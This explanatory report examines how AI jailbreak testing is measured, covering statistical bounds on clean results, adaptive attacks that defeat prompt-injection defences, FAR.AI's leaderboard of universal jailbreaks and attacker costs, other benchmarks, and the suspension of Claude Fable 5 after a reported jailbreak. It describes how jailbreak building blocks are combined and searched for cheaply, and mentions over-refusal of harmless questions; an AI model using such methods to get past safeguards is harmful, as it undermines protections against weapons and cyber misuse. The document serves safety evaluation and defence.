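
The eight suites contain 250 to 2,100 prompts each. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts, 299 prompts are enough to keep its chance of a clean result below 5%, and seven of the suites are that large. If it fails on 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995 prompts, and no suite has that many. At that rate, the model would have a 59% chance of a clean result on AdvBench, a set of 520 adversarial prompts, and a 73% chance on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT.

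Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more prompts. If a new model cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a test using AdvBench would have a 23% chance of detecting the improvement, and a test using the largest suite would have a 59% chance. An 80% chance would require about 3,679 prompts for each model.

These figures make the group look somewhat better than it is. The largest suite, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, and the smallest, XSTest, uses harmless prompts to check whether a model refuses too much. Kaur includes both because people cite all eight to support the same kind of claim about release.

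### The rule of three

A developer that doesn't want to assume two failure rates can instead report an upper bound, the failure rate that would have made a clean result only 5% likely. This bound solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n*. For AdvBench's 520 prompts, a clean result gives an upper bound of about 0.57%, or one failure in 174. Kaur wants developers to publish this figure with every clean result, because they already have the data.

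Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

The bound leaves out what the tester knew beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, illustrate this with a new contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction, so the rule gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known rate for the old agent. A doctor who already expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one could instead be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.11%. That expectation has some basis when a drug closely resembles its predecessor,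 but an AI developer has less basis for predicting how a new model will stand up to jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

A bound that looks cautious can also mislead when used in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when calculated with the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% with the three statisticians' best estimate of that rate. A developer would similarly underestimate the chance that a misuse detector's first alarm was real if it used the upper bound on the detector's false-alarm rate.

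### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers ran into the same arithmetic when they began putting software in charge of aircraft. Civil aviation required critical systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much failure-free testing could support such a claim. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

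*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half, so a thousand hours of testing without a failure give only even odds of another thousand. An engineer who wanted even odds of a billion failure-free hours would first have to test for a billion hours without a failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

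A good track record gives only limited assurance about the next product. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has worked on all of *n* earlier products, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will work on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A developer whose safeguards had held on four earlier models could put the chance that they would hold on the fifth at about 83%, provided the new model and its attackers resembled the old ones.

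These results don't set one limit for every system. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained two decades later that people kept citing them for fixed numerical limits they never proposed. By then, faster computers had made much longer tests possible, and the main doubt had shifted to whether engineers could trust the test set-up and the program that judged the outputs. AI developers are in a similar position, because sending another 10,000 prompts costs little. A grader that misses half of all harmful answers halves both failure rates in Kaur's formula, so the developer needs twice as many prompts for the same evidence.

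### Forecasting failures from near misses

A count of passes and failures doesn't show how often each prompt works. If a tester tries each prompt once, a prompt that works once in 200 tries will usually look the same as one that never works. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how often each prompt works and use this to predict failures that a test was too small to find.

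The researchers estimate, for each test prompt, the probability *p* that the model will respond with the harmful output. They convert the ten highest probabilities to scores using the formula −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods, suggests that the highest score should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit that line and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

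Suppose the most effective prompt in a typical set of 100 gets a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and the most effective in a set of 1,000 gets one 1% of the time. Extending the trend gives about 4.6% for the most effective of 10,000 prompts and 13% for the most effective of 100,000. This forecast gives the developer a warning even if every answer it saw in the test was harmless.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. As a stand-in for useful help, they mostly used the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they predicted whether the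 most effective prompt would work more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

Kaur's limit covers tests that record only a pass or a failure, so it doesn't apply to this method. The developer instead has to assume that the line continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this assumption for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, but they drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and their simulated attackers didn't adapt. The method therefore suits failures that turn up through heavy use better than those that a determined attacker looks for.

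### What a skilled campaign is worth

Kaur's formula also works for a whole red-teaming campaign if the failure rates are replaced by the campaign's chances of breaking an unsafe system and a safe one. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, a campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or one ninth. A tester with a fixed list of prompts, and failure rates of 0.1% for an unsafe system and 0.05% for a safe one, would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much. Two independent campaigns that both found nothing would divide the odds by 81.

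The campaign's failure to break a system is strong evidence of safety because the campaign breaks unsafe systems far more often than safe ones. If it broke 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, a failure would only reduce the odds that the system is unsafe to two thirds of their previous value (0.10/0.15). Five such failures in a row would be weaker evidence than one from the campaign above. If it broke 90% of both, a failure would be no evidence of safety, even though its attack success rate against unsafe systems would still be 90%.

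Kaur made up these rates to illustrate the formula, and real ones are hard to find. Four private red-teaming organisations reported no severe jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra. If each had a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe system and a 10% chance of breaking a safe one, and they worked independently, their reports together would divide the odds that Astra is unsafe by 6,561. If the chances were 20% and 10%, the reports would divide the odds by 1.6.

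A developer can narrow this range with a positive control, a system known to be unsafe. For example, the developer could secretly restore a flaw it had already fixed and record how often a red team finds it. Kaur says developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report the result.

The chance of breaking a safe system is harder to measure, because the tester needs a system already known to be safe. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, so it is good at breaking flawed systems, but nobody knows how often it would break one that was safe enough. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for this chance, so that any error understates how much a clean result proves.

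A developer could badly overstate its evidence by counting every prompt in a campaign as a separate trial. A tester who sends 100 prompts and adjusts each one in response to the last answer has run one trial. A second trial requires a different tester to start without knowing what the first one learned. By this standard, the thousands of hours of testing in Anthropic's bug bounty included far fewer trials than prompts.

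### When attackers choose the prompts

The prompts in fixed test suites aren't independent, because their writers often produce many versions of the same question, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of similarity by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group (here, the number of similar prompts) and ρ is the correlation within a group. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would give about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

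A clean result also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur found that prompts in the adversarial suites AdvBench and HarmBench resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Those queries represent ordinary use, which matters less here than attacks. The test prompts might resemble real attacks quite well, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

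Even a perfect sample of past attacks would go out of date, because attackers don't choose their prompts at random. A weakness that one prompt in a million would hit by chance may be exploitable every time once someone has found and shared it. The failure rate among dangerous requests could then rise from almost nothing to almost 100% without any change in the model, because the rate depends on the mix of prompts as much as on the system. Against a determined attacker, the effort needed for the first success is often a more useful measure. AISI's example safety case expresses this effort as time, and FAR.AI's comparison of four companies' models gives a lower bound on the cost of breaking the ones its testers couldn't break.

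Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The previously reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

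| Defence | Success of static attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which help the model keep to the user's instructions | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Some defences rely on the attacker not knowing how they work. One of these, MELON, let through 76% of attacks from a program that had no information about its design and 95% from one that did. Keeping the design secret helped a little, but a developer who tested only against uninformed attackers would have overrated the defence.

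In Kaur's terms, a clean result on a static test proves very little if weak defences nearly always pass it too. The 12 defences probably make the problem look worse than it is, because researchers rarely publish a defence that did badly on its own static test. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power and didn't include account bans. They tested whether an attacker could break each defence, and didn't measure how hard that would be for an ordinary user. A complete system with several layers could do considerably better.

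One paper concludes that however hard evaluators try, they can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". That failure is stronger evidence for the defence when the evaluators are skilled and try hard. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people broke every defence they attacked. On a subset of the tasks, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the researchers' automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The gap is partly due to comparing the combined results of many people with those of one program.

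### When attack success rates are comparable

Researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that a comparison is fair only if the rates estimate the same quantity and the test measures that quantity accurately.

One study reported 89% success for a new attack and 31% for an established one on the same model. For the new attack, it collected 392 answers to each request and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful. For the established attack, it collected only one answer. If a single answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 answers will be harmful about 98% of the time. The new attack may have been better, but these figures can't establish that because the two success rates were measured differently.

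Attackers can get a model to answer many harmful requests just by repeating them. Chouldechova and colleagues put harmful requests to Llama 2, an open model from 2023, 50 times each with no jailbreak, and got at least one successful answer to 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, also with about 50 tries, although a different grader judged the answers. Most of the other jailbreaks had done worse than repeating the plain request.

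The requests used in a test may not be harmful. That earlier study used 160 prompts that were supposed to break AI companies' rules, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed its ten prompts about political activities and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's rules, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be allowed. The study had reported success rates above 80% in this category as a sign of weak protection, but a model could have answered nine of the ten prompts without clearly breaking the rules.

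A grader's errors can make two equally vulnerable systems appear to differ. The measured success rate is the share of all answers that the grader counts as successes, which includes both the real successes it recognises and the harmless answers it wrongly counts. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time and the grader judges about 80% of the answers from each correctly, yet the measured rate is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. This happens if the grader recognises 76% of the real successes against the first system and wrongly counts 16% of its harmless answers, but recognises 90% and wrongly counts 30% for the second.

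Grading errors matter even more when real failures are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the others, the measured failure rate will be about 1.1%, and ten of every eleven recorded failures will be false. People can check the flagged answers by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did with their successful attacks. Harmful answers that the grader missed are much harder to find, because someone would have to read the answers it passed.

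Researchers usually can't repair an unfair comparison afterwards unless the testers saved detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues lacked such records and had to run new experiments. If a developer keeps every prompt, answer and grade, a reviewer can recalculate the success rate for one try or for 50, and check the grader separately on each model.

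## FAR.AI's comparison of four companies' models

In July 2026 FAR.AI attacked the leading models of four companies with the same prompts and graded every answer with the same automated judge. It published the results as the AI Security Leaderboard. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), points out that until then companies had mostly compared each new model with their own previous one. Such comparisons can show that a model's safeguards have improved, but not how they compare with a competitor's.

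FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How the test worked

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. They adapted most of these, because companies tend to patch the exact wording of attacks that circulate widely. Most of the building blocks do little alone, so FAR.AI combined them. The researchers drew 1,000 at random from over 100 million valid combinations, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from building blocks that tend to work. They didn't tailor either set to a particular model.

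FAR.AI tested each combination with requests from a list of 360, split evenly between chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half ask for technical information that has little or no legitimate use, without stating a purpose. Two specialists reviewed each of these requests. They agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where industry uses some of the same procedures. The other half state a harmful purpose openly. FAR.AI included both kinds because an attacker can often make an openly harmful request look innocent by leaving out the purpose.

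Without a jailbreak, the models refused almost every request. FAR.AI made each request ten times and counted it as answered if any of the ten responses passed the judge. Grok answered 15 of the 180 technical requests, Gemini and Sol answered one each, and Fable answered none. No model answered any openly harmful request.

Sending every combination with every request to all four models would have taken more than two million prompts, so FAR.AI tested in stages. It first tried each combination on eight requests per field and kept those that worked on at least four. It then tried these on 24 new requests and again kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, it tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the field and called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them. A jailbreak that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing the first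 stage, so testing in stages should miss few universal jailbreaks.

A jailbreak counts if it reaches 75% in just one field. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, explains that the people who write ransomware are mostly not the people who build bombs, so an attacker rarely needs a jailbreak that works in both fields. He also concedes that testers may focus too much on universal jailbreaks, since some attackers need only one answer.

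### The automated judge

Many models no longer refuse outright. A model asked about explosives may start helpfully and then give only safety advice, which a crude grader would count as a successful attack. FAR.AI therefore had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, score each answer from 0 to 1 on three measures: how fully it complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and how much of a checklist written for that request it covered. An answer counted as a successful attack if it scored at least 0.75 on each of the first two measures and at least 0.5 on the checklist.

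To check the judge, five of FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand. They then reviewed the 84 answers on which the judge and human disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts. Measured against the labels after this review, the judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. The review could raise the agreement between judge and humans but not lower it, because nobody re-examined the answers on which they already agreed.

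Because the judge missed so many successes, a jailbreak had to work much more than 75% of the time to score 75%. If the misses were spread evenly, it would have to work about 98% of the time. In biology, where the judge missed a third of successes, even a jailbreak that always worked would average only 67%. The misses can't have been spread evenly, because an older model, Grok 4.3, had ten universal jailbreaks in biology. But FAR.AI probably undercounted universal jailbreaks, especially in biology.

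Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't change the comparison between models. That seems right for Grok and Gemini, since the judge missed similar shares of successes against both (23.0% for Grok 4.3 and 24.7% for Gemini). For Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the miss rate is unknown. The hand-labelled sample included 200 answers from earlier models by those two companies, and none counted as a real success after the review. This is mildly reassuring about the models, but it means the sample contained no successes against them with which to measure the judge's miss rate.

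### Two weak models and two that held

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average spending per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Against Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with about 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the shares were 46% and about 2%. The random-search figures therefore reflect a fairly clumsy attacker. Both methods did best in the same fields, so the expert seems to have exploited known weaknesses more efficiently without finding new kinds.

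FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini. The judge's errors may explain part of this, but independent evidence also shows that both companies have stronger safeguards in biology. When FAR.AI sent plain biology requests with no jailbreak, filters outside the models blocked at least 97% of those to Gemini and 80% of those to Grok before the model wrote anything. They blocked none of the plain cyber requests. Cognitive Revolution quotes no company on the reason, but Gleave suggests that everyone started with biology because voluntary commitments focused on it. He also thinks it is easier to separate dangerous work from harmless work in biology than in chemistry, where dangerous manufacturing steps overlap with ordinary ones.

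A newer model wasn't always safer. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten biology jailbreaks that worked on Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every other field. The previous Claude and GPT models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no jailbreaks, so the gap between companies was not specific to one release.

Fable and Sol seem to have got their clean results in different ways. Anthropic's outer filters blocked every plain request to Fable in all five fields. OpenAI's outer filters blocked most of the plain biology and cyber requests to Sol but few in the other fields, so Sol itself refused most of the plain requests about chemistry and explosives.

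FAR.AI sent no harmless requests, so its results don't show how often the safeguards block ordinary users, and a model that refused everything would have tied for first. Fable's biology result is from July, before the August update loosened its filters, so it describes a stricter system than the one people used afterwards.

Even so, the result impressed Gleave, who has worked on this kind of problem for a decade and long expected attackers to keep the advantage. He now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attacker needs detailed help over many messages, because the model has to understand the harmful task and keep working on it without any monitor detecting it. He is less hopeful about dual-use requests, because a monitor may fully understand the task and still be unable to determine whether to block it.

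### What the replies dispute

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said people shouldn't take the results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. An Anthropic spokesperson credited the company's sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment.

Shah has a point, because FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or how much they would help someone who already had a search engine. Timm and colleagues reply that newer models lose little of their ability when jailbroken, and that any universal jailbreak in such fields calls for better safeguards. The 75% rule also excludes isolated failures. But none of this shows how dangerous Gemini's answers were, and a less capable model with weak safeguards could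 pose less risk than a more capable one that is harder to jailbreak.

### What a jailbreak costs

The table's figures of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are averages, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing its spending on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The announcement says that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every field tested. If that means a universal jailbreak in every field, the technical report doesn't support it. The $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one field, and none was universal in biology.

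An attacker also needs only one jailbreak, and ten variations on one idea reveal fewer of a model's weaknesses than ten different ideas do. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated how much a thrifty attacker would spend to find a first jailbreak. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker tests the remaining candidates on more requests, 103 in all, and stops at the first candidate that works on at least 75%. FAR.AI chose 103 using a standard calculation of how many requests are needed to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time.

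With simpler symbols than in the original, the expected cost is

*c* × (8 + 95*s*) × (*V*/*W*) × *R*

Here *c* is the price of one attempt, *s* is the share of candidates that pass the short test, *V* is the number of candidates, and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests. *R* corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 if the successful candidates share only the building blocks that every candidate uses, and it rises as those candidates become more alike.

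Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents, 100 of 1,000 candidates pass the short test, 50 of those would also pass the full test, and near-duplicates double the number of candidates the attacker has to test. Each candidate takes 17.5 attempts on average, 8 for the short test and 9.5 for the full test. The attacker tests 1,000/50 × 2 = 40 candidates, which takes 700 attempts and costs $35. Giving all 40 the full test would take 4,120 attempts and cost $206.

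FAR.AI's estimates for the real models are higher than its simple averages.

| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Grok's weakest field differs between the two methods. By simple average it was cyber, at $24 per jailbreak, but in the second estimate cyber was the most expensive of the four fields in which FAR.AI broke the model. The correction for near-duplicates may explain the difference, because many similar jailbreaks lower the average without making the first one much easier to find.

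Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions and found that the order of the models never changed, though the costs did. The longer test could need from 21 to 441 requests, depending on how small a difference the attacker wants to detect, and its cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of requests. The figures are therefore useful for ranking models, but not for estimating how much money a particular attacker would need.

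### Where the $14,200 comes from

When no candidate works, *W* is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so FAR.AI uses the rule of three to set *W* to about 3. It reports the resulting $14,200 as a 95% confidence lower bound on what anyone searching this way would have to spend.

If *V* is the 1,000 random candidates, the attacker would have to test about 334 of them. Testing each on 103 requests takes about 34,000 attempts, so $14,200 would be about 41 cents an attempt. An attacker trying to save money would drop nearly all of these candidates after eight requests. The search would then take about 2,700 attempts and cost roughly $1,100 at the same price per attempt.

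Timm and colleagues nevertheless report the same $14,200 whether or not the attacker uses the short test, and for all four models regardless of what each company charges, without explaining why. For Grok in chemistry, using the short test cuts their estimate from $719 to $102. If the bound for an attacker who uses the short test is closer to $1,100, it is only about five to eleven times their estimates for Grok in the four fields where its safeguards failed. The announcement claims a gap of more than a hundredfold by comparing an average of $58 with a bound of $14,000 that may be too high. The ranking is much better supported than the size of the gap, because it also rests on the number of jailbreaks, which was 448 for Grok and zero for Fable and Sol.

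Even a correct bound on the cost of breaking Fable would apply only to someone who searches through the same kinds of combinations with FAR.AI's software. A person who finds a working jailbreak on a forum pays nothing. The bound also rises with the number of failed candidates, so a test with ten times as many would have produced a bound ten times as high for the same model. And the random search alone can't rule out a success rate of three in 1,000, or 0.3%, which would mean that some 300,000 of the 100 million possible combinations work.

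The estimates cover only what the attacker pays the AI company for access. They leave out labour and bans, the latter of which AISI's example safety case treats as a large part of an attacker's effort. Gleave doubts that bans add much at present, because resellers sell replacement accounts cheaply. He would like companies to require a minimum deposit, which would make each new account more expensive without forcing users to identify themselves.

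### A floor that models can fail

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the tested kinds can reliably get it to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI says companies can meet the standard with publicly described defences that some already use, such as monitors that read the model's reasoning and filters on requests and answers.

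The standard covers only static attacks. Some of the tested combinations include a follow-up message, but FAR.AI wrote it in advance and sent it regardless of the model's answer. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because searching for them against a live model would have cost too much across so many combinations. It acknowledges that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-protected models, where static attacks tend to stop working. The leaderboard is therefore least informative about the two models that did best on it. According to Cognitive Revolution, a determined expert can still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but needs weeks to do so.

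For this reason, FAR.AI claims only that failing the standard is informative. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that need few resources and that competitors already stop, so its developer can hardly argue that the problem was unsolvable. But a model may pass and still be easy to break in some other way. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard a floor and says that a clean result is "not a certificate of safety".

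The comparison is a good argument for such a test, especially since attackers can choose their target. If Fable refuses a request, they can try Grok. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test more thoroughly. This kind of testing is also cheap enough to repeat with every release.

FAR.AI encourages developers to generate large numbers of these combinations when developing safeguards. This should make models safer against similar attacks, but it will also make passing the standard less informative unless FAR.AI keeps some attacks secret or adds new ones. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard regularly.

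The leaderboard also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one. If an attacker can get equally good help from such a model, stronger safeguards on Grok and Gemini would do little to stop them. FAR.AI has promised to add a section on open-weight models once it works out a fair standard for them.

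FAR.AI also promised to update the leaderboard with each major release. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gives the July results, though all four companies have since released newer models.

### Other ways of measuring the same thing

Other organisations measure safeguards differently, some with adaptive attacks. AISI records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from late 2025, Davies reported that this time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models, though AISI had still broken every system it tested. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, which fits FAR.AI's finding that companies protect best against biological misuse. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how hard models were to break. Davies and FAR.AI both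 credit engineering effort for the gains, and FAR.AI points out that the two strongest systems in its test had more than a year of work behind them.

Measuring the time experts need to break a safeguard has the advantage that people adapt to whatever they face. But the time also depends on the experts' skill, which improves too. If experts get faster while safeguards get stronger, the measured time understates the safeguards' progress. Gleave's 2026 estimate of "weeks" suggests that the time has kept rising for the best systems, but it is informal and comes from a different team.

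Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds, using both one-message attacks and longer conversations. Its figures are also more recent.

| Model | Released | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

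OpenAI's models again did better than Google's. These are newer models and a different test, so the figures can't be used to measure how much either company has improved since July. Gray Swan also runs public competitions. In one that ended on 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models whose names they didn't know. Overall, 2.8% of the messages succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of the participants had any success.

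The length of the conversation can change how models rank. *Proprietary problems*, from the network equipment company Cisco, compares 15 models under single-message attacks and attacks that continue over several turns. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4. Over several turns, the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast rose by more than 54 percentage points, while those for three Amazon models fell.

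A model's settings can affect its resistance to attack as much as the choice of model does. When Cisco switched on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of the longer attacks fell by about 45 percentage points. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 at its highest reasoning level, so the model's safeguards may be weaker at faster settings than the leaderboard shows.

Two days before FAR.AI's announcement, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco had bypassed the safety filters of major chatbots within five turns. This finding and FAR.AI's clean results can both be true, because a model can occasionally give a harmful answer without having a universal jailbreak.

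Two hypothetical models show how such measures can rank models in opposite orders. The first gives a harmful answer to 5% of attacks of every kind. The second does so for only 0.1% of attacks, except for a single rare jailbreak that works 90% of the time. The second model does far better on a test of average success per attempt, but worse on a count of universal jailbreaks. An attacker who needs one harmful answer would soon get it from the first model, while one who needs dozens would do better with the second, after finding or being given the jailbreak.

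Artificial Analysis, an AI testing firm, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index would again change the ranking of models that refuse too much. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the score combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight. A model could top FAR.AI's test by blocking everything, but it can't top this index that way. However, a model with excellent protection against weapons requests could lose points for refusing harmless questions, so the score doesn't measure security alone. So far, the index tests only common jailbreak techniques.

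| Yardstick | Attacks used | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | Fixed combinations of known techniques | Number of jailbreaks that work on at least 75% of requests in a field |
| Davies | Experts who adapt to the system | Time to find a universal jailbreak |
| Gray Swan | Single messages and longer conversations | Chance that one attempt succeeds |
| Cisco | Single messages and longer conversations, scored separately | Share of attacks that succeed |
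| Artificial Analysis | Common techniques | Refusals of harmful requests combined with answers to harmless ones |

F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a commercial ranking, places Grok 4.7 third, just behind two Claude models. FAR.AI tested an earlier Grok model. The difference from FAR.AI's results may mean that SpaceXAI has improved its safeguards since then, or that the two rankings measure different things.

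The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, got less reassuring results for all four companies. Its investigators bypassed safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Gliha and Freeman (2026) in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) adds that the investigators tested the platforms covertly in spring 2026 and needed less than 12 hours for each.

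GAO's and FAR.AI's findings on Claude and ChatGPT could both be right. GAO tested a few months earlier, and its investigators needed only one feasible plan, for either a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid, while FAR.AI's attacks had to get detailed answers to at least 54 of 72 requests in a field. GAO's scenarios also seem to have required less specialised knowledge than many of FAR.AI's requests. Safeguards built to stop a novice from making a virus may do little against someone who wants help choosing a target.

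## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the scale for rating jailbreaks

About seven weeks before FAR.AI reported finding no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted the model over a single reported jailbreak. Anthropic then switched Fable off for everyone for almost three weeks. Nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as a failure of Fable's safeguards, so Anthropic and the government drew opposite conclusions from much the same report.

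### What testers had found before the release

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for people who defend important computer systems. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Anyone who removed Fable's safeguards would have access to the same abilities.

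Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that an external bug bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. Outside red-teaming organisations hadn't found one for long, multi-step tasks either, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Another outside partner asked Fable for help with planning attacks, avoiding detection and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). Fable refused every request, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

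Three days later, Anthropic said that testing had totalled thousands of hours and that the US government was among the testers. The Miami Herald reported that, according to a person close to the company, the government had approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives a weaker version from a similar source, in which Anthropic notified the government several times and the government didn't object. If officials approved the release, they reversed their own judgement within days, but they may never have made a judgement if they merely didn't object.

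Most of these results concern universal jailbreaks, so they are weak evidence about narrow ones, which unlock a single behaviour. Anthropic accepts that narrow jailbreaks exist for every safeguard in the industry. It relies on obstacles and quick detection to counter universal jailbreaks, as it did for Opus 4, and keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to help with this.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

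Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June about a jailbreak its researchers had found. It isn't clear why Amazon was testing Fable. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

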